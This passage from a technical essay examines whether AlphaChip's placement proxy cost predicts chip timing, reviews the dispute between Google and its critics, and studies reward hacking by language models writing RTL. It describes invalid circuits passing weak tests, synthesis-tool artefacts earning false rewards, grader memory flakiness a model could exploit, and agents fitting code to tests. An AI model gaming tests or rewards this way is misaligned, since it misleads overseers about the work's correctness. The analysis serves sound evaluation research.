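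- On MemPool in 45 nanometres, the human layout has the worst score but only the fourth-best timing of six.
- On Ariane in 45 nanometres, RePlAce has the worst score, and its timing is worse than the human layout's but better than the commercial placer's.

Even BlackParrot behaves differently at 12 nanometres, where the better score goes with the better timing in 8 of the 15 pairs, about what chance would give. The commercial placer, which did so well at 45 nanometres, has about three times the total timing shortfall of simulated annealing at 12 nanometres.

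A better score does not generally mean worse timing, but it is a weak predictor of timing when the layouts come from different methods. Comparing methods by their proxy cost also favours methods designed to minimise it. According to Cheng and colleagues, many of the reinforcement-learning placers that other researchers have proposed since 2021 were published with results only on old contest circuits and no post-route metrics.

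### Does the score rank good layouts correctly?

Comparing different methods mixes up two things, the quality of the score and the habits of each placer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also took 30 layouts of Ariane in 7 nanometres, all from AlphaChip trained from scratch and all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and routed every one. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of layouts and asks whether two measures put them in the same order:

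$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means complete reversal. For the proxy cost, the correlation was 0.40 with routed wirelength, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with TNS. In other words, the layout with the better score had the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs and the lower power in about 66%, but for timing the figure was about 55%. (The paper does not state whether TNS went in as a negative number or as a size, so the 0.09 could point either way, but it is too small for this to matter much.)

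If two measures were unrelated, their correlation across 30 layouts would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The correlations for wirelength and power are therefore unlikely to be chance, while the one for timing is indistinguishable from zero. A similar test in the first assessment, with 15 layouts of Ariane in 45 nanometres, gave correlations of 0.26, 0.05 and 0.05, but with so few layouts even 0.26 could be chance.

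One objection is that the sample contains only good layouts. Leaving out the bad ones lowers a correlation even if the score works well over the full range, much as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation ρ, if the relationship is linear with constant scatter and selection shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes

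$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.7 over all layouts would drop to 0.28 among layouts with 30% of the original spread. So a score that is good at rejecting terrible layouts may still show only a weak correlation among good ones.

There is some evidence that a better placement score means a better chip. In the first assessment, Cheng and colleagues took the agent's finished layouts and randomly swapped macros of the same size. The swaps increased routed wirelength by 16% on Ariane and 34% on BlackParrot, and power by 1.5% and 6.5%. By minimising the proxy cost, the agent had evidently found arrangements much better than random ones.

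Late in its search, an optimiser is choosing among good layouts. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane in 7 nanometres, all nine runs ended with proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965. If the score cannot rank layouts in this range by timing, it cannot guide the agent towards faster ones. The score also ranks timing poorly over a wider range. Seven methods' layouts of the same design have proxy costs from 0.928 to 1.461, and in 13 of the 21 pairs the layout with the better score has the worse timing, although this comparison also includes differences between the placers.

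Among the nine repeat runs, the layout with the better score also has the better timing in 31 of 36 pairs, a rank correlation of 0.72. Among ten runs of simulated annealing on the same design, this is true of 29 of 45 pairs, a correlation of 0.29. Nine layouts are a small sample, and the test with 30 deserves more weight, but the lack of a link between score and timing is less certain than the 0.09 alone would suggest.

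No quick score could predict timing perfectly, because some of the variation arises after macro placement. In the nine runs, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average for the proxy cost and 55% for TNS. In another test, the group changed only the random seed for grouping cells into clusters and ran simulated annealing on each of the five resulting clusterings. The proxy costs stayed within about 2% of one another, but the worst timing violation was between 95 and 104 picoseconds in four layouts and 398 picoseconds in the fifth. Some of the weakness in the correlation therefore comes from the layout tool's unpredictability rather than a fault in the proxy cost.

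### What people do with the same score

Partcl and Hudson River Trading's *macro place challenge 2026* ranked entries by their average proxy cost on 17 academic benchmark circuits, using the same formula and weights of 0.5. On a leaderboard from after the deadline, the top entry averaged 0.985, compared with 1.458 for RePlAce and 2.125 for simulated annealing.

The organisers planned to run the top seven entries by this score through the full OpenROAD flow, including on one or two hidden designs, and to award the main prize for the resulting timing and area. An entry could not win that prize if its timing on any design was worse than both RePlAce's and simulated annealing's.

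The rules also ban resizing the clusters of small cells. They describe cluster size as "a proxy-only concept" and fix it at its original value. Resizing clusters to lower the score would be a clear case of reward hacking, because it would change the density and congestion in the proxy calculation without changing the circuit. The rules do not indicate whether anyone tried it. Google's agent cannot do it, because it only chooses macro positions.

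Moving the clusters remained legal. Naveen Venkat writes in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, which was produced with AI help, that once estimated wirelength was low, the team's score improved mainly through density and congestion. The team moved clusters late in the search because doing so could relieve congestion without making macros overlap. (The post-deadline leaderboard lists the team as disqualified over a single overlap, so the title's claim is in doubt.) Improvements that came only from cluster positions would disappear in the San Diego group's evaluation, because the commercial tool discards those positions.

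Choosing finalists by proxy cost can also mean relying on very small differences in score. The seventh entry on that leaderboard averaged 1.0103 and the eighth 1.0109. If timing is nearly unrelated to the score among good layouts, that gap is no reason to think the seventh entry would produce the faster chip.

### A poor proxy or reward hacking?

The proxy cost and the post-route metrics are clearly a hackable pair, since they rank many layouts in opposite orders. A stricter test is whether the post-route metrics stall or get worse as optimisation improves the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues did not test this directly, because they routed finished layouts rather than following one agent through training, but two of their comparisons come close.

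The first comparison is between the old and new versions of simulated annealing, which minimise the same proxy cost but differ in how strongly they optimise it. On BlackParrot in 45 nanometres, the new version lowered the proxy cost from 0.921 to 0.878 and routed wirelength from 30.9 to 28.9 metres, but total negative slack (TNS) worsened from −1,840 to −3,013 nanoseconds. The timing result fits the pattern of reward hacking. On MemPool, also in 45 nanometres, the proxy cost fell from 1.489 to 1.175 and wirelength fell too, but TNS improved from −11.7 to −5.9 nanoseconds. These are single runs of a method whose timing results vary widely.

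The second comparison is between AlphaChip trained from scratch and AlphaChip fine-tuned from Google's weights. The seven test cases considered here are BlackParrot in all three technologies, MemPool in 45 and 12 nanometres, and Ariane in 7 and 12. In all seven, the fine-tuned agent has a better score and shorter routed wires. Its timing is better in five and worse in two. If the extra training had taught the agent to exploit errors in the wirelength estimate, routed wirelength should have stayed the same or grown. The timing results are too close to an even split to show much, but they give no sign that timing gets worse as the agent improves.

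On this evidence, the proxy cost is a poor predictor of timing rather than a reward that the agent has learned to hack. It measures wirelength, which mostly improves as the score does, but omits timing, which varies with little relation to the score. The most striking mismatch, the BlackParrot layout with the best score and the worst timing, came from simulated annealing, which has no policy to train, so at most it shows that an optimiser can produce a layout whose score overstates its quality.

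A much more direct test would be to route an agent's best layout at ten points during training. With three repeats to average out some of the noise in timing, this would take 30 routed layouts, as many as the correlation test used.

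## What do Google and its critics disagree about?

In the 2021 *Nature* paper, Google's researchers wrote that their placement agent could lay out a chip block in under six hours and match or beat human experts on every key measure. The evidence came from five blocks of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. Critics inside and outside the company have disputed the claim ever since, and Google's researchers have objected to the critics' experiments.

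Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led the *Nature* work and have since founded a chip-design company. Andrew Kahng belongs to the San Diego group that tested the method. He also helped create RePlAce, one of the programs the agent reportedly beat, and reviewed the paper for *Nature*. Igor Markov, who wrote the longest critique, works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

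### Did the agent beat existing methods?

The *Nature* paper compared the agent with human designers, simulated annealing and RePlAce. In 2022 a second team at Google argued that the comparison was unfair to simulated annealing and RePlAce. Its unpublished study, *Stronger Baselines*, had Markov and Google engineer Satrajit Chatterjee among its authors. Markov (2023) recounts in *The False Dawn* that the team let simulated annealing make two more kinds of change to a layout, gave it a better starting point and allowed it the same computing time as the agent. The team tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. The improved annealing typically reached a better proxy cost than the agent, and did so sooner.

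Critics say Google misused RePlAce. RePlAce is designed for many separate small cells, but in the *Nature* experiments Google ran it on the same few large clusters that the agent used. When run as intended on one of the IBM circuits, it produced a layout with an estimated wirelength of 27.5, against 44.1 for the agent. Markov attributes part of that difference to the agent's coarse grid, which pushes small macros apart.

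Google's researchers reject the internal study. An internal committee declined to publish it in 2022, finding its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments", according to a court declaration quoted by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They say they also gave the committee short scripts that let the agent outperform the improved annealing. Outsiders cannot check either side's results on the TPU blocks, but the San Diego group tested its own annealing program on public designs and got results similar to those in *Stronger Baselines*. Annealing had the better proxy cost in six of nine test cases and shorter routed wires in seven, while the two methods did better on timing about equally often.

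The agent also needed far more computing. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning it on the BlackParrot processor in 45 nanometres took 21,507 processor-hours, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Annealing took 896, and Cadence's commercial placer took fewer than three. At the Google Cloud prices they quote, fine-tuning would cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36.

Google's best evidence against commercial tools is a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. The agent beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 15 to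 1 about once in 2,000 times. The study remains unpublished because, according to Goldie and colleagues, the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. Readers cannot tell how Google set up the commercial tools, and Markov writes that court documents describe complaints inside Google about misconfigured commercial tools.

Goldie and colleagues also object that the San Diego group compared a 2020 method with commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues responded by running three versions of Cadence's placer, the oldest being 19.1, on the Ariane processor in 7 nanometres. Version 19.1 needed 13% less routed wire than the fine-tuned agent, but its timing was worse, with a total negative slack of −129 nanoseconds against the agent's −105. On this design, then, the use of newer software does not explain the commercial placer's shorter wirelength.

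Markov also objects to the *Nature* paper's claims of timing improvements. The agent's score leaves out timing, which commercial tools optimised afterwards. Crediting the agent with the improvements therefore required a statistical significance test, which the paper did not include. The statistical objection is sound, but it does not settle whether the improvements were real.

### Were the replications fair?

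Google's researchers mainly object that the San Diego group, in its first tests in 2023, did no pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early, and tested on old chip technologies.

Goldie and colleagues call pre-training (practice on other blocks) the method's key advantage, and compare leaving it out to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They report that on Ariane, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. The San Diego group replied at the time that it could not reproduce the pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the pre-training code, Communications of the ACM (2023) reported. Goldie and colleagues answer that the public code always supported pre-training, which only means running the method on several examples. But Google also wrote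 in its instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones.

In August 2024 Google released the weights of a pre-trained agent, and Cheng and colleagues tested it. Pre-training helped on BlackParrot in 7 nanometres, cutting the proxy cost from 1.044 to 0.908 and the routed wire from 11.4 to 8.9 metres. On MemPool Group in the same technology, the pre-trained agent succeeded where training from scratch failed to converge. Google was right that the 2023 tests had left out something useful. However, simulated annealing still did better on BlackParrot, with a proxy cost of 0.808 and 7.3 metres of routed wire.

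Pre-training may still help more at Google than it did in San Diego. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes an agent that practises on blocks from earlier TPUs and then places blocks for the current one. Markov suggests that Google may benefit from reusing the agent on successive revisions of a design, and he interprets a 2022 follow-up by Google's team as showing that pre-training improves quality only then. If so, both sides could be reporting their own results accurately.

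The 2023 tests used less computing power than Google had, with 26 programs instead of 512 collecting the agent's experience and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The updated tests used 256 collectors and kept the 8 processors. Cheng and colleagues defend this by citing the same 2022 follow-up, in which Google's engineers recommended a batch size that 8 processors can handle and described extra collectors as a way to save time. Their most convincing answer comes from Google's public version of Ariane, on which Google's own reference run had a proxy cost of 0.787 and annealing reached 0.750. The San Diego group's runs of Google's method reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained agent, so the group was evidently running the method at least as well as Google had on that design.

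Goldie and colleagues argue that training was stopped early, citing training curves for four blocks that had not levelled off. The updated tests doubled the recommended training from 200 iterations to 400, and the group running them restarted runs that failed. Some still failed, and of two runs with identical settings on the same machine, one could converge and the other not.

The complaint about old technologies has only a partial answer. The first tests used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, whereas Google's blocks were at 7 nanometres or below. At such small sizes, factories often print one layer in several passes, which makes wiring congested at lower densities, so the weights in the proxy cost may need to change. Markov replies that halving every coordinate also halves every estimated wirelength, so the ranking of layouts stays the same. This is true of wirelength but doesn't address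 congestion. Cheng and colleagues added two kinds of 7-nanometre test, but one uses an academic technology, and the other, Google's public Ariane, lacks the timing and layout data needed for a full routing run. For Ariane, they could compare only estimated wirelength after placing the small cells, which was 0.94 metres for the pre-trained agent, 0.93 for a human, 0.80 for annealing and 0.75 for Cadence's placer.

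### Did a commercial tool help the agent?

The *Nature* paper did not mention that Google used a commercial tool's rough cell positions when grouping the small cells into clusters. Markov regards this as a serious omission because the agent's results might be partly due to the commercial tool's layout. In their 2023 tests, Cheng and colleagues found that using a commercial tool's starting positions shortened routed wires by up to 10%.

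Goldie and colleagues reply that the agent never sees those positions, which were used only to even out the sizes of the clusters. They object that the San Diego group removed the information by piling every component onto a single point, which produced badly formed clusters and made a poor result unsurprising. In their own test on a TPU block, they did not use the positions and had the clustering program balance the sizes itself. Wirelength improved slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133, and TNS worsened slightly, from −2.47 to −2.58.

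One block is weak evidence. A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* pointed out that the block was sparsely filled, at about 24% density, and had far less wire than the blocks in the original paper, so a bad layout might have been hard to find.

The San Diego group's newer results support Google here. On Ariane in 7 nanometres, Cheng and colleagues trained the agent once with the commercial tool's positions, three times with all cells piled at a single point, which differed each time, and once with no positions. The four runs without the tool's positions all had shorter routed wires and better timing than the run with them. These are single runs on one design, and the earlier result came from older code, less training and a different technology. Still, the critics have a better case about disclosure than about the effect on quality. Google described its use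 of the tool's positions in its public code in June 2022 and, according to Goldie and colleagues, has since dropped the step from production.

### Can outsiders check the results?

Nobody outside Google can rerun the five TPU comparisons, because Google has not released the blocks. Goldie and colleagues say that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the code became public, and that the public code is enough to reproduce the method. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues still considered the data and code incomplete, partly because of the two components that Google released only in compiled form.

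Goldie and colleagues make the same complaint about their critics. They say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 2023 tests in 45 nanometres and never received them, and that the 12-nanometre designs depend on a manufacturer's confidential data. The complaint had some merit, since Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can regenerate the clustered circuits from 2023 because the clustering program gives a different result each time. For the updated tests, they found a way to fix the program's random seed, and they published their scripts and results. The 12-nanometre figures are still scaled to protect the manufacturer.

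Public test circuits would avoid most of this. Google's researchers used some from a 2015 contest in a follow-up paper, but Markov notes that its claimed improvements were in proxy cost, not in measurements of the finished layout. Google and DeepMind supplied no benchmark results when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them in 2024. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told the magazine that Google's approach used 35% more wire than RePlAce, averaged over 18 chips. That figure comes from the San Diego group's runs, so it is not separate evidence.

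A 2023 macro placement contest scored entries on 198 hidden designs, and Markov reports that the top six teams all used conventional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter. The contest also penalised slow methods, so its results are weak evidence of how good a layout Google's agent could produce if it ran for days.

As of 2026, neither Google nor Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, has published a comparison with rival placers on public benchmarks. The company launched in December 2025 on the strength of their work on AlphaChip (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025), and had raised $335 million by the time of VKTR's report. In November 2026 it released a language model and reported a score of 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* gives no placement results,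 though it reports that a private variant of the model runs the company's chip-design platform.

### What does a manufactured chip prove?

Google's reply to much of this is that it builds chips with the method. Goldie and colleagues list the layouts that went into finished designs:

| Tape-out or adoption | Chip | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | TPU v5e | 10 |
| September 2021 | TPU v5p | 15 |
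| October 2022 | Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | 25 |
| March 2024 | Axion, a general-purpose processor | 7 |

MediaTek, a large chip designer, has also extended the method for its most advanced chips. In its endorsement on Google DeepMind's page, the company says it used AlphaChip's technique with "the industry's best practices", so the gains it reports come from the combination.

A working chip shows that the agent's layout was usable. But commercial tools and engineers do the rest of the design, so even a mediocre macro layout can lead to a working chip, perhaps with longer wires or higher power than necessary. Finding out whether the agent's layout was better than the alternative would require comparing the two, and Google does not manufacture a second version of each block for comparison.

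Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method on unimportant blocks even where it was inferior, a practice known as dogfooding. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, saying Google cares far more about an expensive chip project than about a research paper. They add that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the agent, even after it was outperforming human experts on the metrics. The growing number of adopted layouts suggests that the engineers found them useful, but the evidence would be stronger if the list also included the number of layouts they rejected.

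Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on average than the TPU design team's in all three TPU generations. This compares AlphaChip with an alternative, but the agent is rewarded partly for reducing wirelength. The blind study, in which engineers judged layouts by their final measurements, is better evidence of quality than the wirelength figures or the finished chips.

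### The journals and the court

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question" and that its editors were investigating. The next day it retracted an admiring commentary Kahng had written to accompany the paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Kahng's view had changed after new information about the methods came out.

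The investigation ended in Google's favour, and *Nature* did not retract or correct the paper. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message from a *Nature* editor saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". That September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum in which the researchers described more of the method, including the initial placement. The decision was not based on a new experiment, though, and it came before the San Diego group's updated results.

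*Communications of the ACM* published a version of Markov's critique in its November 2024 issue. Goldie and colleagues complained that Markov had not told readers about co-writing *Stronger Baselines* or working for Synopsys, though Markov's April 2024 preprint discloses both. ACM, the magazine's publisher, later attached an expression of concern to the article, saying it was investigating the content and the transparency of the disclosures. The notice was still in place in 2026, and ACM had not published an outcome.

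Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and the engineer brought an employment lawsuit that includes a claim under California's whistleblower law. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) alleges that Google retaliated against the engineer for warning that the research was misleading. Google's researchers cite a court declaration in which a company investigator recalls Chatterjee admitting to having no evidence of fraud. In July 2023 a judge tentatively refused to dismiss the whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims, according to *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (Bloomberg Law, 2023), and the case went forward that August. Such a ruling decides only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported since.

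### What the dispute leaves open about reward hacking

The main critics argue that the agent places macros worse than other methods do. None of them accuses it of exploiting its reward, and how well an agent does against other methods doesn't show whether it is exploiting errors in its score. Simulated annealing usually reaches a better proxy cost than the agent, so at least part of the agent's shortfall comes from optimising the score too weakly.

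Responding to the complaint that it stopped training early, the San Diego group reported that training to convergence made some important chip measurements worse and others better. The declines point towards reward hacking, which can lower quality as training continues. But Markov, who quotes the group, does not say which measurements worsened or by how much, and timing varies so much between runs that one or two measurements could easily worsen by chance.

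Goldie and colleagues accept that the proxy cost correlates only weakly with the final measurements, and regard this as normal in machine learning. They give the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next word. They also cite AutoDMP, an NVIDIA placer whose developers found that similar costs did track final quality. A weak signal can be enough to learn from, but neither example shows what happens to the final measurements once Google's agent has used up the easy improvements.

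Google could provide better evidence from the blind study by publishing each layout's proxy cost beside the engineers' ranking. If the agent's layouts had much lower proxy costs than the others but only slightly better final measurements, the proxy cost overstated their advantage. The finished TPUs can't be used to check this, because engineers see the routed results first and can discard a layout that had a low proxy cost but turned out badly.

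## What gets through when tests and synthesis reports set the reward?

A language model that writes RTL can change the circuit itself, unlike a placement agent, which moves the blocks of a finished circuit. The model can therefore save area or power by leaving out something the chip needs. Whether such a design earns a high reward depends on the tests it has to pass first.

### How a training program grades RTL

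*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained to write Verilog and the program that grades its answers. The grader feeds the same random inputs to the model's code and to a reference design for the task, which is assumed to be correct, then compares their outputs after each change of the clock. The code counts as correct only if the outputs never differ. For circuits whose outputs depend only on the current inputs, the test covers 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs each. The grader checks 15 designs a second by running 32 tests in parallel.

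A test with 100,000 random inputs catches most ordinary mistakes. If a fault affects a fraction p of all possible inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Testing 100,000 inputs will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one input in 1,000, but it will miss a fault that affects one in a million about 90% of the time.

In a hypothetical example, a circuit should output 1 when two 32-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Two random 32-bit numbers match about once in 4.3 billion tries, so if the grader draws every input with equal probability, a design that always outputs 0 would pass the test 99.998% of the time. That design would also need no logic gates, so no working comparator could beat it on area or power. Circuits with memory are even harder to test, because a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs, such as a reset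 in the middle of an operation.

ChipSeek, the method behind the two SiliconGym training runs described earlier, synthesises each answer that compiles and passes simulation, then adds a bonus to the correctness reward for good power, area and delay figures (PPA). In one batch of 256 answers that Zhang and colleagues timed, 106 reached synthesis. The bonus makes the quality of the tests more important because it favours small designs among those that pass, even if they are small because something is missing.

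Sometimes the simulator never tests the design. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes building a training loop for RTL in which a testbench could exit without announcing a pass, in one case after trying to open a missing input file before it reached the model's code. A grader that treated any normal exit as a pass could reward every design on such a task. The training loop therefore gives a reward of 1 only when the official test explicitly reports success. A design that fails gets 0, and a run that still has no verdict after a retry is marked −1.

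### Smaller circuits that do something else

Zhang and colleagues examined 508 designs that had passed simulation and had usable PPA figures. In 54 of them, the area appeared to be more than 5% smaller than the reference's. The team put these 54 through stricter checks, including formal equivalence checking, and 31 turned out to be invalid:

| Result of the stricter checks | Designs |
|---|---|
| The formal tool found inputs that make the outputs differ | 24 |
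| The design broke the rules on starting values | 5 |
| The input and output ports did not match | 2 |
| The formal tool found no difference within 20 steps | 14 |
| The formal tool proved the circuits equivalent for all inputs | 8 |
| The formal tool ran out of time | 1 |

The shortened counter from earlier is one of the five that broke the rules on starting values, because it relied on a starting value that a manufactured chip would not have. A design with the wrong ports does not fit the surrounding circuit, even if it works well on its own.

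The largest saving the paper describes in detail comes from a module called audio. The reference design uses 33-bit counters and takes its output from a selected bit. The rewrite uses narrower counters, equality tests and control flags, which reduced the area by 34.9%. The rewrite passed simulation, but the formal tool found an input sequence that produces a wrong output at step 19.

A narrower counter can pass a test and still be wrong, as a much smaller circuit shows. Suppose a 4-bit counter repeatedly counts from 0 to 15 and sends a pulse whenever it reaches 5. A rewrite with a 3-bit counter needs a quarter less storage, and its first pulse also comes at tick 5. But the 3-bit counter starts again after eight ticks, so its second pulse comes at tick 13 instead of tick 21. A simulation that stops at tick 12 shows no difference. The audio rewrite also changed how the circuit responds to a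 reset, so its fault may depend on particular inputs as well as on how long the circuit runs.

The depth of the formal check matters for the same reason. A check that stopped at step 18 would have passed the audio rewrite. The 14 designs that passed a 20-step check could still differ from their references at any later step, so only the eight with complete proofs are certain to match. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the depth of each proof, so that a training program can require deeper proofs for circuits with memory.

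The results show that a reward based on simulation and area would have given credit to 31 invalid designs, but not that any policy learned to look for such flaws in the reward. The paper says only that the 508 designs come from a collection called CodeV-PPA. It does not say what wrote them, or whether their author was a model rewarded for small area.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the other 454 designs would have failed the same checks. If 57% of those would have failed too, the tests were simply poor, but if only 5% would have, selecting for small area was picking out the broken designs. The second explanation seems likely, since removing necessary logic is an easy way to shrink a circuit, but confirming it would require the missing failure rate.

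### Savings that disappear with another synthesis tool

A rewrite can be correct without improving the design. In SiliconGym's training run with open-source tools, 178 answers across 33 designs passed the tests and had better combined power, area and delay than their references, as measured by those tools. Zhang and colleagues then scored the same answers with Genus, a commercial synthesis tool. On the Genus scores, 34 were better than the reference, 98 were within 0.1% of it, in effect a tie, and 46 were worse.

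One of the ties is simple enough to follow at the level of gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The model replaced a compact expression over a group of signals with an explicit list of pairwise comparisons. Yosys, the open-source synthesis tool, built the reference from 20 XNOR gates and the rewrite from 10. Half the area and half the power at the same delay give a combined score of

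$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25,$$

which is the score that the rewrite received, an apparent improvement of 75%. Genus built the same 10-gate circuit from both versions, so its score was 1.00, meaning no change.

These gate counts fit a circuit that compares each of five signals with the other four. That makes 20 comparisons but only 10 different results, because comparing a with b gives the same result as comparing b with a. On that reading, the model had removed duplicates that Genus removes anyway. Yosys also produced 10 gates from each version when Zhang and colleagues turned on an option that merges a design's modules before optimising it, so the reward depended on running Yosys with that option off.

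Changing that setting does not remove every false gain. In another tie, the model rewrote the part of an adder that computes the carry. Yosys built each version from five cells, and the rewrite scored 0.87 because its 12.5% shorter delay and lower power outweighed its 4.8% larger area. The score was the same with the merging option on. Genus used a single ready-made adder cell for each version, so the difference disappeared.

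The open-source tools can also underrate an improvement. For a circuit that divides a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one, the model replaced a long series of shifts and subtractions with Verilog's own division and remainder operators. The open-source tools gave the result a score of 0.93, while Genus gave it 0.30, a much larger gain because lower is better.

Some of the shortfall among the 178 answers is the optimiser's curse, because they were selected using the open-source tools' own scores. Selecting answers that Genus rated highly and scoring them with Yosys would help separate this effect from a real bias in the open-source tools. The 178 answers also come from every stage of the run, including the model before any training, and the paper does not break them down by stage, so we can't tell from them whether false gains became more common during training.

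Training barely changed the average scores described earlier, and those scores show no sign that reward hacks got through. A second model, trained with rewards from the commercial tools, improved by 1.46 percentage points under Genus and 1.70 under the open-source tools. But Genus reported identical figures for the untrained model and both trained models on 20 of the 24 designs, so four small circuits account for all of the improvement under Genus.

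Changing the simulator made even less difference. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with an open-source simulator and another with a commercial one. When tested under the commercial simulator, the models solved 44.08% and 44.24% of the problems. Testing them under the open-source simulator instead changed each result by less than 0.2 percentage points, so neither model can have relied much on quirks of its own simulator. But both simulators ran the same tests, so an incorrect design that the tests fail to catch would pass under either.

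### The same design with different rewards

Rewards can also depend on the computer that runs the tests. Zhang and colleagues found a 23-line design that drove memory use to 16.4 gigabytes in the CodeV-R1 grader. In a stress test, they graded four identical copies at once in shared memory. The computer ran out of memory and shut down some processes, and the copies received rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1.

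Fixing the memory budget for each test made the scores repeatable, but they still depended on the size of the budget. The same design passed with plenty of memory and scored zero under a tight limit.

Time limits have a similar effect. With a ten-second synthesis limit, nine answers in one batch timed out and lost their PPA bonus. With longer limits, eight of them finished in 18 to 34 seconds and earned it. A short limit teaches a model to avoid designs that are slow to synthesise, even if they would make better chips.

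In one benchmark task, the commercial simulator accepted all 20 of a model's answers, while the open-source one rejected all 20 because it did not support a Verilog statement the answers used. Training on such rejections penalises correct code.

None of this is reward hacking, because the copy that scored 0 was as good as the three that scored 1. But a model could exploit it where training compares each answer with others in the same batch, because an answer that used up the shared memory and made the others fail would score better by comparison. Zhang and colleagues do not report a model doing this.

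### Repairing a design until it passes

Tests can also mislead an agent whose weights never change, if it keeps revising a design until they pass. HORIZON, the NVIDIA system that Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, reached the 100% pass rate described earlier by having OpenAI's GPT-5.3 revise the code until the tests passed.

The amount of repair varied widely. Two older benchmarks needed only two rounds. On the task of completing partly written code, from a newer NVIDIA benchmark called CVDP, the pass rate was 3.2% after the first round and reached 100% only after 82. (The 100% includes one task in another benchmark that never passed. Yu and colleagues counted it as solved because they traced the failure to a mismatch between the task's specification and its test.)

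Each extra round is another chance for a wrong design to get through. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, and each of its wrong attempts has an independent 1% chance of passing the tests anyway. After 82 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.99^{82} \approx 56\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that reads the failure messages can do better than chance, either by fixing the fault or by fitting its code to the tests. Yu and colleagues' earlier caution is about fitting code to the tests. They recommend keeping the feedback for repairs separate from the tests that decide the final score, but they did not measure how many of their own passing designs were wrong.

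Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) did measure this in *ChipArc*, for a similar system on the same benchmark. Their agent produced 448 designs that passed the official CVDP tests. The team checked the 216 designs that had a trusted reference against it, reran tests with different random inputs, and found that 31 designs, or 7% of the 448, were functionally wrong. The real number could be higher, because more than half of the designs had no reference. The team then turned the counterexamples into new tests, which rejected 22 of the 31.

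The *ChipArc* paper also describes a fault in an encryption circuit. After finishing a calculation, the controller written by its agent waited for the start signal to drop before accepting another. It ignored any new start pulse that arrived during this wait. The official tests always left a gap of several clock cycles between calculations, so they never produced this timing, and another 24 tests also missed the fault. A formal check found it with a 12-step example, and an eight-line change fixed it.

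### Passing hidden tests as well

Holding back some tests from the agent catches many more faults, though not all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, asked four coding agents to build hardware that runs small language models. The agents could debug against public tests, but hidden tests and other checks decided whether a design was accepted. In the main part of the benchmark, 148 designs passed every public test and then failed final acceptance, 115 of them on the hidden tests. When the researchers tried the tests on 48 designs with known defects, the public tests alone rejected three and the complete evaluation rejected 43.

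This kind of hardware is hard to test because it stores results and uses them again later. Suppose a memory saves a result before the next part of the circuit is ready to receive it, then saves it again after the delay. The current output is still correct, but the extra entry will corrupt a later one. In a small constructed example, the stored data was wrong at the second step, but the chosen word was not wrong until the sixth. A test that compared only the first five words would have passed the design.

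Even designs that passed the hidden tests often had faults. The researchers ran 69 accepted designs on 32 new sequences each, with conditions such as memory delays and resets during operation. Of the 69 designs, 45 failed at least once within the number of steps that the original tests had covered. Only 85 of the 2,208 runs failed, about 4%, so a low failure rate per run can hide a high share of faulty designs. These faults matter because a chip can't be patched as easily as a program.

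Pressure to improve performance also put correctness at risk. In a separate part of the benchmark, the agents started from a correct design and tried to make it at least 5% faster with almost no extra area. Of 1,536 attempts, 569 met the target and another 571 ended without a correct design, even though returning the original would have been correct.

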